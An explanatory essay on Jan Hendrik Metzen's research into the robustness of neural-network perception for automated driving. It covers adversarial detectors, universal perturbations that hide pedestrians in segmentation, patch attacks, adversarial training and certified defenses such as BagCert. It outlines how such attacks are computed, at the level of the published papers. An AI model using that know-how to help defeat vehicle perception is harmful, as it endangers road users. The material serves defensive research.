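# Jan Hendrik Metzen's views on robustness and validation for safety-critical perception

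## Metzen's career and the ways machine vision can fail

Jan Hendrik Metzen is a computer scientist who researched machine vision from March 2016 to August 2024 at the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence, a research unit of the German engineering company Robert Bosch. He mainly studied a weakness of neural networks, the programs behind modern image recognition, which learn from example images instead of following hand-written rules. A network that does very well on ordinary test images can still fail when someone tampers with the picture, when fog or sensor noise degrades it, or when the scene is unusual. In an automated car, such a failure can cause the software to overlook a pedestrian. Metzen and his colleagues therefore argued that good average scores are not enough for safety-critical uses. They worked first on attacks and defenses, later on mathematical guarantees, and finally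 on ways to find errors before they occur in traffic.

### From robotics to vision, and on to language models

Metzen worked in robotics before moving to machine vision. According to a résumé Metzen kept during the Bosch years, Metzen studied computer science at Münster, then spent almost ten years in Bremen at the university's robotics group and the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). The research there covered brain-computer interfaces, robot learning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and Bayesian optimization (finding good settings in few trials). Metzen also earned a doctorate at Bremen, led a team of about ten researchers on robot learning from 2013 to 2015, and ran the Bremen side of an EU project on surgical robotics.

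Metzen started at Bosch as a research scientist working on adversarial examples (inputs deliberately altered to make a model err) and neural architecture search (the automated design of networks). In January 2020, Metzen became Senior Expert for "Robust Scalable Perception", which included technical leadership on deep learning for the wider Bosch group. Metzen's personal website describes the main aim of the Bosch research as making AI, and computer vision in particular, "robust, reliable, and safe".

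Metzen left in August 2024 and became a Senior AI Researcher at Aleph Alpha, a German AI company. In a later résumé, which includes a figure from March 2025, Metzen lists the pretraining and optimization of language models as the new focus, including an architecture without a tokenizer (the component that normally cuts text into word pieces before a model processes it). Soltys (2026) reported on September 16, 2026, in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*, that Aleph Alpha would combine with its Canadian competitor Cohere under the Cohere name, with headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. According to CFi.CN's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), the Heidelberg office is to focus on research, and the merger still needed regulatory approval when it was signed.

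### Joint papers and a few solo statements

Metzen's views on robustness are known mostly from the introductions and conclusions of joint papers, so attributing them takes some care. In machine learning, author order customarily indicates each person's role, though there are many exceptions. The first author has usually done most of the experiments and writing, and the last is usually the senior person who supervised the work and often chose the question. Authors in the middle contributed something, but their position does not show what or how much. The website's publication list places Metzen first on a 2023 paper about systematic errors, last on a 2022 paper about patch attacks, and fourth of seven on a 2024 paper about image synthesis. A first-author paper is decent evidence of what Metzen thought important, but a middle position shows little more than that Metzen consented to the text.

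The most useful document that carries Metzen's name alone is a job advertisement from July 2019, *PhD position on "Robust Deep Learning in the Physical World"* (Metzen, 2019). In it, Metzen wrote that perception based on deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) "often lacks sufficient robustness for real-world applications", and cited as signs of this adversarial examples and "fragility in face of natural distortions not foreseen during training". Metzen's explanation was that such networks perceive differently from people, relying too much on texture and on brittle features of their training data. Metzen suggested addressing this with new architectures, training procedures or forms of regularization, meaning constraints that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. The advertisement is only a few sentences long, was written to attract applicants, and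 does not argue for its claims, but it does show that Metzen treated malicious and natural failures as symptoms of one defect. Metzen's joint papers make the same connection.

Metzen also has a patent first filed in October 2017. Patent Leaderboard's *Jan Hendrik Metzen*, a list of US patents issued in 2023, names co-inventors for two of Metzen's three patents that year and none for this one. The European Patent Office's *Method and apparatus for improving the robustness of a machine learning system* (2023) summarizes the invention, a detector that checks whether someone has manipulated the data entering a machine-learning system. Engineers first harden the system by training it to give the same output for an original input and a manipulated copy. They then compute new manipulations against the hardened system and train the detector on those. This order makes sense because a detector trained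 on attacks against the original system might miss the ones that still work against the hardened one.

Bosch's own statements are similar to Metzen's, but they are the company's. Bosch's *Deep Learning*, an overview of its research, describes deep-learning systems as "often brittle in real-world deployments". It lists open problems that include whether a network can cope with situations absent from its training data, how reliable its confidence estimates are, and how to validate it for safety-critical use. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, all at Bosch, wrote *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) without Metzen. It also starts from the premise that safe automated driving has to take account of the peculiar properties of deep networks. Since others at Bosch share the general concern, Metzen's contribution lies in the specific attacks, defenses and search methods.

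### What a perception system does

A perception system is the part of a vehicle or machine that turns sensor data, here camera images, into a description of the scene. In PatSnap's copy of the patent text, sensors such as video cameras, radar or ultrasound measure the surroundings, a control system works out a command from their signals, and an actuator carries it out. The actuator can be a partly autonomous robot, "for example a (partly) autonomous motor vehicle". Bosch lists robotics, health care and smart cameras as fields of use besides driving, but most of the examples in this line of work are street scenes.

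Image classification gives one label to a whole picture, and object detection draws boxes around the things it finds. Semantic segmentation labels every pixel with a class such as road, car or person, so an image of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels gets about 2.1 million labels. A planner can use these labels to tell roughly where the drivable surface ends and where a person begins. If the network labels a pedestrian's pixels as "road" and no other sensor detects the pedestrian, the later stages of the system have no basis for braking. Bosch describes networks that handle several detection and segmentation tasks at once to save computing hardware. These tasks share layers, so an input that disturbs the shared layers may disturb every task that depends on them.

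### Attackers and the world

Failures of such systems differ in who or what picks the difficult input. Sometimes a person picks it, as with an adversarial perturbation, which is a small change to an input, hardly visible to people, computed to make a model err. Training a network involves calculating how its error changes when its internal weights change. An attacker runs nearly the same calculation on the pixels and nudges each one in the direction that increases the error. For an image x with correct label y and a network f, the attacker looks for a change δ that alters no pixel by more than a small limit ε, such that f(x + δ) ≠ y.

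An attacker ordinarily has to compute a new perturbation for every image, which is difficult against a moving car. A universal perturbation can be computed in advance because it is a single fixed pattern that makes a model err on most images it is added to. In a 2017 attack by Metzen and colleagues, such a pattern made a segmentation network miss pedestrians. The attacker still needs some way to alter the whole camera image. An adversarial patch requires less access because it changes only a small region of the image, for example with a printed sticker. The attacker controls that region completely and can make its colors as glaring as they like, and the patch need not cover the object that the network gets wrong.

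Common corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog or compression, degrade an image without an attacker. They may change every pixel, but no one has tuned them to a particular network's weaknesses. A sharp image can also be hard for a model if scenes of its kind were scarce in the training data. A model has a systematic error when it fails unusually often on a group of inputs that people would recognize as belonging together. Bosch gives unusual weather and rare objects in the scene as examples of such corner cases.

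This division changes what a safety engineer needs to know. If there is an attacker, the engineer needs to know whether any harmful input exists within the attacker's reach, since a competent attacker will look for it and use it repeatedly. When there is no attacker, it also matters how often hard inputs occur and how often the system fails on them.

### Why a good average can mislead

The average error rate on a test set weights each group of images by its share of the set, so it can be low even when the error rate within a small group is very high.

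In an invented example, a camera system has to report whether a person is in the road ahead. One test image in 1,000 shows a person under an open umbrella, and the system misreads 40% of those images. These errors add 0.04 percentage points to the total error rate (0.001 × 0.40 = 0.0004). If the system errs on 2% of all other images, its total error rate is 2.04%. Reducing the error rate on umbrella images to 2% would lower the total only to 2.00%.

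Nobody would notice this from the total error count. A test set of 10,000 images would contain about ten people under umbrellas and four errors on them, among roughly 200 errors overall, and chance alone makes the overall count vary by about 14 between such test sets. Looking at the ten umbrella images separately would show an alarming four failures in ten, and this is easy to do once somebody has thought of umbrellas.

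Suppose the maker collected its images in a dry city and sells the system in a rainy one, where umbrellas appear in 1 image in 5. This is a domain shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The same 40% error rate on umbrella images now adds 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points, and the total error rate rises to 9.6%, although the network has not changed. The rainy city may well lie inside the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the maker intends the system to work. If so, the maker has promised performance that the original test did not cover.

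Heinzemann, another Bosch researcher, concludes in the talk *Testing Deep Learning-based Visual Perception for Automated Driving* that this field needs several diverse test sets. The umbrella calculation is one reason to agree. The average is even less informative under attack, because a person carrying a working patch can make every image in which it appears hard.

### Testing, proof and search

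Claims about robustness can rest on different kinds of evidence, but all of them start from clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Claims about robustness to attacks also need a threat model, which specifies what an attacker knows and is allowed to change. For example, the attacker might know the network completely and be allowed to replace one square covering 2% of the image. Without a threat model, "robust" has no definite meaning, because an attacker who may repaint the entire image can always make the model fail.

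The most direct approach is to attack the model and count how often it still gives the right answer. A defense is empirical if researchers have measured its strength only against the attacks they tried. The standard example is adversarial training, in which developers attack the network at every training step and adjust its weights so that it gets the attacked images right. Training seeks weights that minimize the worst error an attacker can cause, averaged over images, but the attack used in training only approximates that worst error. A weak attack in training or testing can therefore make a defense look better than it is, and a stronger attack may later break it.

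A certified defense comes with a proof that no attack within a stated threat model can change the prediction on a given image. It covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. BagCert, a method from 2021 that Metzen helped develop, provides such proofs for patches. The corresponding measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which the proof holds. For one model, one set of images and one threat model, the figures fall in a fixed order:

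certified accuracy ≤ true accuracy under the worst attack ≤ accuracy under the attacks tried ≤ clean accuracy

If a model keeps 80% accuracy under every attack tried and has a certified accuracy of 60%, its true worst-case accuracy is between the two. But the proof applies only to the threat model it assumes. A proof for a single patch covering 2% of the image gives no assurance about a 4% patch or about fog. A network can also be provably stable on an image that looks nothing like the ones it will process on the road.

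Finding rare subgroups requires a search, because no one can list in advance every way a street may look odd. Developers can collect or generate images of many describable kinds, measure the error rate for each kind and look for unusually high ones. PromptAttack, which Metzen and colleagues published in 2023, does this with images generated from text descriptions. If the images are faithful to their descriptions, a high error rate on one kind establishes a real weakness, which developers can try to repair with more training data. But a search that finds no weakness may have missed one. How much reassurance it provides depends on how many kinds of scene it covered and how closely its images resemble what the camera will record.

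## 2017 to 2019: attacks on driving scenes and the first defenses

### A detector that calls for a human

In 2017, most research on adversarial perturbations aimed to make classifiers harder to fool. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), Metzen, Genewein and colleagues tried to detect the attacks instead. They warned that vulnerability to these perturbations could prevent the use of deep learning in safety-critical applications, and considered it particularly severe where human safety is at stake, as in autonomous driving. They proposed that a semi-autonomous system that detects an attack should switch off autonomous operation, call for a human and warn that someone may be manipulating it. Detecting an attack is less demanding than classifying the attacked image correctly, but it only helps if a person can take over in time. That is harder to arrange in a moving car than in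 face recognition, the paper's other example, where a person can check someone's identity.

The detector is a small network that branches off from one of the classifier's layers. It takes that layer's output as input, instead of the raw pixels, and outputs a probability that the image contains an attack. Metzen and colleagues trained the classifier as usual. They then computed an attacked copy of every training image, froze the classifier's weights and trained the detector to tell the originals from the copies.

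They tested it on CIFAR10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes. The classifier was right on 91.3% of clean test images. The detector had to sort an equal mix of clean and attacked images, so guessing would give 50%. It was right more than 80% of the time for every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and more than 90% of the time for attacks that pushed it below 10%. On larger photographs from ten classes of ImageNet, a much bigger collection, the detector reached 85% or more, except against the weakest setting of one attack, where it did no better than chance. A detector trained on a stronger setting of the same attack reached 78% there, so they attributed this failure to the training process rather than the attack.

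Metzen and colleagues concluded that perturbations, though nearly invisible to people, follow patterns regular enough for a network to learn. The detectors usually recognized attacks similar to or weaker than those they were trained on, but often missed stronger ones. The researchers wrote that a detector for safety-related uses would have to handle many kinds of attack at once, and left this to future work.

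False alarms are another difficulty. A detector with 90% accuracy may raise a false alarm on one clean image in ten. At 30 camera images per second, that would be about three false alarms every second, far too many for a system that hands control to a human each time.

### Attackers who know about the detector

An attacker who has access to the detector as well as the classifier can look for a change that fools both. Metzen and colleagues built such an attack themselves. It searches for the perturbation that maximizes

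(1 − σ) × classifier's error + σ × detector's error

where σ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much effort goes into evading the detector. With σ at 0.3 or 0.4, the ordinary detector fell almost to chance while the classifier's accuracy stayed below 30%.

To fix this, they retrained the detector against this attacker. At every training step they computed new attacks on the current version of the detector, choosing σ at random each time, so that detector and attacker kept adapting to each other. The retrained detector was right more than 70% of the time for every value of σ. This is a clear improvement, but the test allowed attacks to change each pixel by only one brightness level out of 255, and 70% is still low given that guessing would be right 50% of the time.

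Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten detection methods, including this one, and found ways around all of them. They confirmed that the detector caught 99% of simple attacks. Against a stronger attack by someone unaware of the detector, the best version they could train caught 81% but also flagged 28% of clean images. An attacker who knew about the detector defeated it completely, with images that people could not tell from the originals. Carlini and Wagner describe only the standard training, not the retraining against an informed attacker, so their result does not directly show how well the retrained detector would have done.

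Detection has improved since then but is still unreliable against informed attackers. Rojas (2025) compared a new detector with three established ones in a Leiden master's thesis, *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection*. On handwritten digits, informed attacks failed against all four. On photographs of house numbers, they got past the new detector about 20% of the time and the others nearly always. On CIFAR10 and ImageNet, they got past every detector tested. These last results are more relevant to driving because street scenes are far more varied than digits.

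*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, November 2026) describes a second network that checks the classifier's answers and was trained against attackers who know about it. With false alarms on about 5% of clean images, it missed between 51% and 58% of attacks of the type used in training, while four simpler detectors missed at least 97%. When the attacker's limit applied to the total size of the change instead of the change per pixel, the new network missed about 95% on two of three datasets. Training against informed attackers accounted for most of the gain, and without it the network missed 99.8% of attacks in one test. Metzen and colleagues were therefore right in 2017 about how to strengthen a detector, but no detector in these studies is reliable enough to trigger the handover to a human that they planned.

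### One pattern that hides pedestrians

Metzen was also third author of *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation* (Fischer, Kumar and colleagues, 2017), which tested attacks on driving scenes from Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs with hand-labeled pixels. They computed a separate perturbation for each image and hid over 85% of the pixels that a segmentation network had labeled "person", while preserving over 97% of the background. They left open whether this could work in the physical world.

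In October 2017, Metzen, Kumar and colleagues presented a way to compute a universal perturbation for the same task in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*. To create targets, they ran the network on 1,700 training images with pedestrians and replaced every "person" label in its output with the nearest other label, such as road. Starting from a blank pattern, they calculated how each pixel should change to bring the network's output closer to the target, averaged this over all the images and took a small step in that direction. They repeated this 60 times and never let the pattern change a color value by more than 10 on a scale from 0 to 255, which people notice only on closer inspection. They built the pattern from a repeated square tile so that it had less room to fit peculiarities of the training images.

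The authors then added the finished pattern to 500 images they had not used to construct it. It hid 92% of the pixels that the network had previously labeled as pedestrians and preserved 86% of the background. At a noise level of 2, it hid only 34%. The attack also depended on giving the few pedestrian pixels nearly all the weight in the calculation. With equal weights for all pixels, it hid only 41%. Both measures compare the network with its own earlier output, so they do not count pedestrians it had already missed. The attack also changed 14% of the background, and the authors conceded that a person who looked closely at the output would probably become suspicious.

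The same pattern worked without adjustment on CamVid, another collection of street scenes, where it hid 84.5% of pedestrian pixels and preserved 79.6% of the background. Transfer to a different network was less successful. The authors tested this with another pattern, built to make the network output one fixed street scene whatever the camera recorded. They tried it on PSPNet, a segmentation network with a different design. The overlap between PSPNet's output and the correct labels fell from 75.8% to 8.8%, but the overlap with the attacker's chosen scene was only 9.5%. An attacker who does not know the network might thus be able to ruin its output without controlling it, but engineers could notice a nonsensical street more easily than a normal-looking one without pedestrians.

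In the introduction, Metzen and colleagues described an attacker who hides all pedestrians to deceive an emergency braking system. In the conclusion, they cautioned that nobody had yet presented a practical attack on an automated driving system. They wrote that their method "does not directly allow an adversarial attack in the physical world", because the attacker would need precise control over the digital image. Someone with that much access to a car's camera data could probably do harm by simpler means. The experiment is strong evidence that a segmentation network can be fragile, but it gives little idea of how likely such an attack is in traffic.

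### Shared adversarial training

By 2019 the threat looked more realistic. In *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, Mummadi (listed as Kumar on the 2017 papers), Brox and Metzen cited other researchers who had put a semi-transparent sticker on a camera, which in effect adds the same perturbation to every image. Their own experiments were still digital. They asked whether a defense could succeed against universal perturbations even though defenses against attacks tailored to each image had mostly disappointed.

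Their argument rests on three kinds of risk. Let L(x) be the network's error on an image x, and let δ be any perturbation within the attacker's limit:

- Expected risk = average over all images of L(x)
- Universal risk = maximum over δ of the average of L(x + δ)
- Adversarial risk = average over all images of the maximum over δ of L(x + δ)

Expected risk involves no attacker. For universal risk, the attacker must choose one δ for all images, while for adversarial risk they may choose a new δ for each. It follows that

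expected risk ≤ universal risk ≤ adversarial risk

The universal attacker can choose a δ of zero, which changes nothing, so their best choice causes at least as much error as no attack. An attacker who tailors δ to each image can still use the same δ on every image, so they can do at least as well as the universal attacker.

Suppose a network gets four images right, and each of four possible perturbations fools it on a different one of them. An attacker who can tailor the perturbation to each image raises the error rate from 0% to 100%. If the attacker has to use one perturbation for each pair of images, the error rate is 50%, and with one perturbation for all four it is 25%. Larger groups leave the attacker less freedom, so the risk falls from adversarial risk (100% here) toward universal risk (25%).

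Standard adversarial training reduces adversarial risk, which is an upper bound on universal risk. The bound is loose, however, and the network loses accuracy on clean images while learning to resist attacks that a universal attacker could not carry out. Training on universal risk would match the threat exactly, but computing a new universal perturbation at every step takes too long. Mummadi and colleagues therefore divided each batch of training images into groups, computed one shared perturbation per group and trained the network on the perturbed images. With groups of 64 on CIFAR10, this took 189 seconds per pass through the training data, the same as standard adversarial training. Two earlier defenses against universal perturbations took 3,118 and 3,840 seconds. Like standard adversarial training, the method is an empirical defense.

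The gain was measured by searching for the smallest universal perturbation that made the network err on 75% of images. On CIFAR10, its size rose from 14.9 to 22.7, on the same scale from 0 to 255, without any loss of clean accuracy, and to 44.1 when clean accuracy fell from 93.25% to 90%. On 200 classes of ImageNet, it rose from 8.4 to 15.0 without any loss of clean accuracy, and to 25.6 when clean accuracy fell from 77.6% to 72.7%.

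Mummadi and colleagues counted an attack on Cityscapes as successful only if it produced the intended effect on 95% of pixels. The following table gives the smallest successful perturbation they found.

| Training | Universal, attacker chooses the output | Universal, any wrong output | Tailored to each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.9 | 8.5 | about 3 |
| Standard adversarial | 62.5 | 25 | 11 |
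| Shared adversarial | 111.7 | 47.8 | 5.9 |

Both kinds of adversarial training lowered the network's overlap with the correct labels on clean images from 49.3% to roughly 45%.

These results support the argument that robustness may be achievable against universal attacks even where it fails against tailored ones. After shared training, a universal perturbation had to be so strong to succeed that the attacker's chosen scene visibly dominated the picture, while a tailored one still succeeded at a size of 5.9. Mummadi and colleagues offered a plausible explanation. A tailored perturbation can weaken the edges of a particular building or person, but a universal one can only add structure, because its maker does not know where those edges will be. Shared training mainly teaches the network to ignore added structure, which also explains why it protected less well than standard adversarial training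 against tailored attacks.

The Cityscapes evidence has gaps, though. A better search might find smaller perturbations than those in the table, and Mummadi and colleagues checked the universal ones on only 16 images. The 95% threshold also favors the defense. Pedestrians usually cover a small part of a street scene, so hiding them may take a much weaker pattern than changing the label of nearly every pixel, and the reported figures do not cover the pedestrian-hiding attack of 2017. Some attackers also fall between the two types. Someone who knows which junction a car will cross could prepare a perturbation for a small group of similar images, and might then weaken edges that all of them share. Mummadi and colleagues made a good case that universal attacks are easier to resist, but they did not show that a car defended this way would keep detecting pedestrians.

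### Early work on guarantees

Metzen had begun working on provable defenses before this study appeared. In *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018) counted the 2017 detector among the "heuristic" defenses and noted that attackers had quickly broken a "distressingly large number" of these. They considered it crucial to develop certified defenses as well. Metzen is a middle author, and the method extends Wong and Kolter's *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017), so the paper is better evidence that Metzen was interested in guarantees than of what Metzen thought about them.

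The method considers all allowed versions of an image at once, because there are too many to check one by one. The exact set of outputs they produce is too complicated to calculate for a large network, so Wong and colleagues calculate a simpler, larger set that is certain to contain it. If every point in the larger set gives the correct label, no allowed attack can succeed.

The method enlarges the set at the network's individual units. A common type of unit passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose that, across all allowed versions of the image, a unit's input lies between −1 and 3. The method replaces the bent line relating the unit's input to its output with a triangle that contains it. An input of 1 gives an output of exactly 1, but the triangle allows anything from 1 to 1.5. The proof may therefore fail for a safe image, but it never succeeds for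 one where an allowed attack can change the network's prediction. During training, the developers adjust the weights to reduce the worst error within the enlarged set, which makes more images provable.

In the 2017 version, the computing needed for this calculation could grow with the square of the number of units. The 2018 paper made this growth linear by sending a small number of random vectors through the network and estimating the required sums from the results. The exact calculation remains possible after training, so the estimates need not weaken the final guarantee. Wong and colleagues also extended the method to networks with shortcuts between layers, a standard feature of modern designs, and arranged several networks in a cascade, where each later network handles only the images the earlier ones could not certify.

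They reported the share of test images on which they could not rule out an error under attack. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they reduced this share from the previous best of 5.8% to 3.1% for changes of up to a tenth of the brightness range. On CIFAR10, they reduced it from 80% to 36.4% for changes of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255, which corresponds to a certified accuracy of 63.6%.

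The guarantee came with much lower accuracy. The cascade with this result misclassified 35.9% of CIFAR10 images even without an attack, compared with 8.7% for the ordinary network in the 2017 detector study. For changes of up to 8 levels, a common limit in empirical studies, about 71% of images remained uncertified, and nearly all of those were misclassified even without an attack. A car maker could hardly use a network with error rates this high, even if its predictions were reliably stable.

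Size was the other limit. Wong and Kolter had called their original method "completely infeasible" for ImageNet, and the 2018 paper did not reach that scale either. It includes a joke about having "scaling" in the title when the experiments stopped at CIFAR10, though its networks were more than ten times larger than any certified before. Even at the reduced resolution of the 2017 attack, a Cityscapes image has 512 times as many pixels as a CIFAR10 image. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Powered Networks* (2023) reported that provable defenses still worked much less well on ImageNet than on small datasets.

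Wong and colleagues ended by suggesting that working out the threat model, meaning which perturbations a network should withstand, might matter even more than finding better architectures. Their proofs covered only faint noise. From 2021 on, Metzen and other colleagues sought guarantees against printed stickers instead.

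## 2021 to 2023: guarantees against adversarial patches

### One patch for a whole fleet

An attacker needs only a printer to use an adversarial patch. Metzen and Yatsura (2021), in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, called patches one of the most relevant threats to autonomous systems, mainly because a working pattern can be reused so easily. Others can copy it and use it against every system with the same perception component, without access to any particular car. This makes it feasible to attack "an entire fleet of cars of the same vendor", for example with a sticker at a junction.

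Cars on sale have proved harder to attack than networks in laboratories. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) used publicly available networks to compute stickers, then tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from four popular car models with them. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, source network and car, 28 failed completely and two worked every time. The average success rate was 6.7%, compared with 51.6% in the studies that had introduced the attacks. One likely reason is that the cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it, so a sticker has to hide the sign at every moment when the camera might detect it.

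This weakens the case for alarm more than it weakens the fleet argument. The stickers came from other networks, but the fleet argument concerns cars that share one. An attacker could buy one of those cars and try patterns on it until one works, and the two successes show that a pattern that works can be very reliable.

Metzen and Yatsura concluded that automated cars and similar systems should contain a "fail-safe fallback component" that combines provable robustness against patches, fast computation and high accuracy on clean images. They wanted proof because empirical defenses are robust only against known attacks. Other researchers had already broken two patch defenses by including the defenses' image processing when they calculated the attack. This weakness is more serious in a fleet, since an attack invented after the cars are sold would work on all of them until the maker updates the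 software.

### Training against a stock of patches

Metzen also kept working on empirical defenses. In January 2021, a month before his paper with Yatsura, *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches* (Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher, 2021) presented a way to train networks against patches that work on many images. Like shared adversarial training, the method avoids computing the worst attack from scratch at every training step.

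The new method keeps a stock of patches, 1,000 in the main experiment, and improves them while the network trains. At each training step it draws five at random, picks the one that causes the largest error, strengthens it in five small steps and trains the network on the patched image. It then moves the stored patch a quarter of the way toward the stronger version, so that later training steps start from a good attack. Each stored patch targets its own wrong class, which keeps the stock varied.

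Metzen and colleagues tested this on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, with patches covering about 14% of the image. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

| Training | Clean images | Attack starting from random noise | Worst of four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55 | 3 | 2 |
| Standard adversarial | 57 | 6 | 6 |
| Shared adversarial | 58 | 7 | 6 |
| Universal adversarial | 49 | 41 | 9 |
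| Meta adversarial | 59 | 56 | 53 |

They also tested it on a traffic-light detector, using Bosch's own street images and patches covering 0.45% of the picture. The detector's score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when it misses lights or reports lights that do not exist. An attack reduced the score from 0.41 to 0.09 after ordinary training, but only to 0.38 with the best version of the new method.

The results are strong, and the new method did not reduce clean accuracy in the photograph test. But the table also shows why Metzen and Yatsura wanted proofs. Universal adversarial training, an earlier method by other researchers, seemed to work as long as attacks started from random noise, but attacks that started from a piece of a real photograph reduced its accuracy from 41% to 9%. Someone may yet find an attack that does the same to the new method, and Metzen and colleagues claimed only that it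 "remains robust against all evaluated attacks".

### How BagCert works

BagCert, the method of Metzen and Yatsura, limits how far the influence of a patch can spread. Each output of its network depends only on a small square of the image, 7 by 7 pixels in the best version for CIFAR10, whereas the output of an ordinary network may depend on every pixel. Metzen and Yatsura achieved this by using filters that process one position at a time in place of most of the filters that combine neighboring positions.

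A CIFAR10 image has 32 by 32 pixels, and the network produces an output for each of these 1,024 positions. Each output depends only on a square of 7 by 7 pixels, so a patch of 5 by 5 pixels can affect at most 11 × 11 = 121 outputs, or 12% of them. With squares of 13 by 13 pixels, the patch could affect 17 × 17 = 289 outputs, or 28%. Smaller squares therefore make proofs easier, but each output is then based on less of the image.

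Each output gives every class a 1 or a 0, and the class with the highest total becomes the prediction. Because an output can add at most 1 to a class's total, a patch cannot decide the result by making a few outputs extremely confident.

To prove that an image is safe, the program checks every position where the patch could be. For each one, it builds a worst-case map of votes by setting all votes within the patch's reach to 0 for the correct class and 1 for every other class, and leaving the rest unchanged. If the correct class still wins for every position, no patch of that size can change the prediction. The program needs to run the network only once per image, because the remaining steps only count votes.

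Let Δ be the vote for the correct class minus the vote for a rival class at one output, so that Δ is 1, 0 or −1, and let R be the number of outputs the patch can reach. Metzen and Yatsura gave two tests, which an image must pass for every rival class:

- Condition 3.3, the simple test: the sum of Δ over all outputs > 2R
- Condition 3.2, the sharper test: the sum of Δ over the outputs beyond the patch's reach > R, for every position of the patch

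The simple test assumes that every output within the patch's reach voted for the correct class and not for the rival. The patch could then turn each Δ from 1 to −1, lowering the sum of the Δs by 2 per output. The sharper test sets Δ to −1 for each output within reach and checks whether the actual votes of the other outputs offset these.

In the paper's small example, the correct class leads by 5 votes and the patch can reach 3 outputs. The simple test requires a lead of more than 6, so it fails. But the outputs beyond the patch's reach contribute 4 votes to the lead, and the 3 within reach contribute only 1. In the worst case, those 3 contribute −3 instead, and the correct class still wins by 4 − 3 = 1, so the sharper test passes. The sharper test typically raised certified accuracy by about 3 percentage points for the same network, with no noticeable extra time for rectangular patches.

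Training aims directly at these proofs. Let m be the correct class's lead over its strongest rival. For a patch that reaches r outputs, the simplest possible loss is 0 if m > 2r and 1 if not. Metzen and Yatsura did not want to fix the patch size in advance, so they averaged this loss over all values of r from 0 to a maximum R:

loss = 1 − min(m, 2R) / 2R

With m = 5 and R = 3, the loss is 1/6, because the lead is large enough for five sixths of the patch sizes considered. Training therefore increases the lead only until it covers the largest patch. This kind of loss is called a margin loss. A small change in the weights usually does not change the yes-or-no votes, which leaves training without a direction. Metzen and Yatsura therefore treated each vote as if it came from a smooth curve when calculating how to adjust the weights.

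### Is this good enough for a fallback?

On CIFAR10, the best version of BagCert reached 86% clean accuracy and 60% certified accuracy against 5 by 5 pixel patches, which cover 2.4% of the image. An earlier method that tracks the range of possible values through the network had reached 47.8% and 30.3%. BagCert checked all 10,000 test images in 43 seconds on one graphics processor. Block smoothing, which classifies many copies of an image with all but a small block hidden, took 788 seconds and gave slightly weaker guarantees. A variant of block smoothing that leaves a column visible took 28 seconds, but its certified accuracy fell almost to zero against wide, flat patches. BagCert's certified accuracy was at least 40% against 24-pixel rectangles of any shape. On ImageNet, with patches covering about 2% of the image, it was 22.9%.

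BagCert comes closest to meeting Metzen and Yatsura's requirement that a fallback be fast. It needs about 4 milliseconds per CIFAR10 image, although street images are much larger. It is much further from meeting their other two requirements. The network misclassifies 14% of clean CIFAR10 images, well above the error rate of the ordinary classifier from 2017. It also provides no guarantee of a correct answer for 40% of CIFAR10 images and 77% of ImageNet images.

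It is also unclear how the component would be fail-safe. BagCert gives a label whether or not the proof succeeds, and Metzen and Yatsura did not explain what a car should do when the proof fails. The car might slow down, but the proof fails on at least 26% of clean CIFAR10 images (100 − 60 − 14), so it would slow down very often. BagCert made certification much more efficient, but it was not yet the fallback that Metzen and Yatsura called for.

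### Guarantees for individual pixels

BagCert works because a patch's influence stays local. But image recognition was moving toward networks with attention, a mechanism that lets every part of an image influence every other part. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022), with Metzen as last author, showed that a patch covering 0.5% of the image can draw most of this attention to itself, cutting one such classifier's accuracy on ImageNet to 0% and an object detector's score to below 3%.

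In *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022), Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, with Metzen again as last author, developed a defense that works with any segmentation network, including those with attention. They called certified defenses "crucial for safety-critical applications" because attackers can use a new attack immediately. To their knowledge, nobody had published a certified patch defense for segmentation before.

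Hiding parts of an image is a common way to neutralize patches, but segmentation also needs labels for the hidden pixels. Yatsura and colleagues therefore use inpainting to reconstruct the hidden parts from their surroundings, then run the segmentation network on the completed images. Their method offers two kinds of guarantee.

With certified recovery, the system should output the right label despite the patch. The method divides the image into columns as wide as the patch and makes five versions of the image, each showing every fifth column with the rest filled in. A patch can overlap at most two columns, so it can affect at most two versions. If a pixel gets the same label in all five versions of a clean image, a patch can change at most two of those labels, and the majority vote stays the same.

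With certified detection, a patch may change the label, but the system must then raise an alert. Here each version of the image hides one column, and the columns overlap enough that at least one hides the whole patch, wherever it is. The system accepts a pixel's label only if the full image and all versions give the same one. If an attacker adds a patch to a clean image on which they all agreed, a version that hides the whole patch is unchanged and still gives the old label. If the patch changes the label in the full image, the labels disagree and the system raises an alert.

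Yatsura and colleagues tested both on ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes with 150 classes. Detection certified the correct label for 63.6% of pixels against a patch covering 1% of the image. It left the ordinary output unchanged, but raised false alerts on 20% of correctly labeled pixels in clean images. Recovery certified 46.2% of pixels against a patch half that size, but the overlap between its output and the correct labels on clean images was 24.9%, compared with 53.1% for the undefended network.

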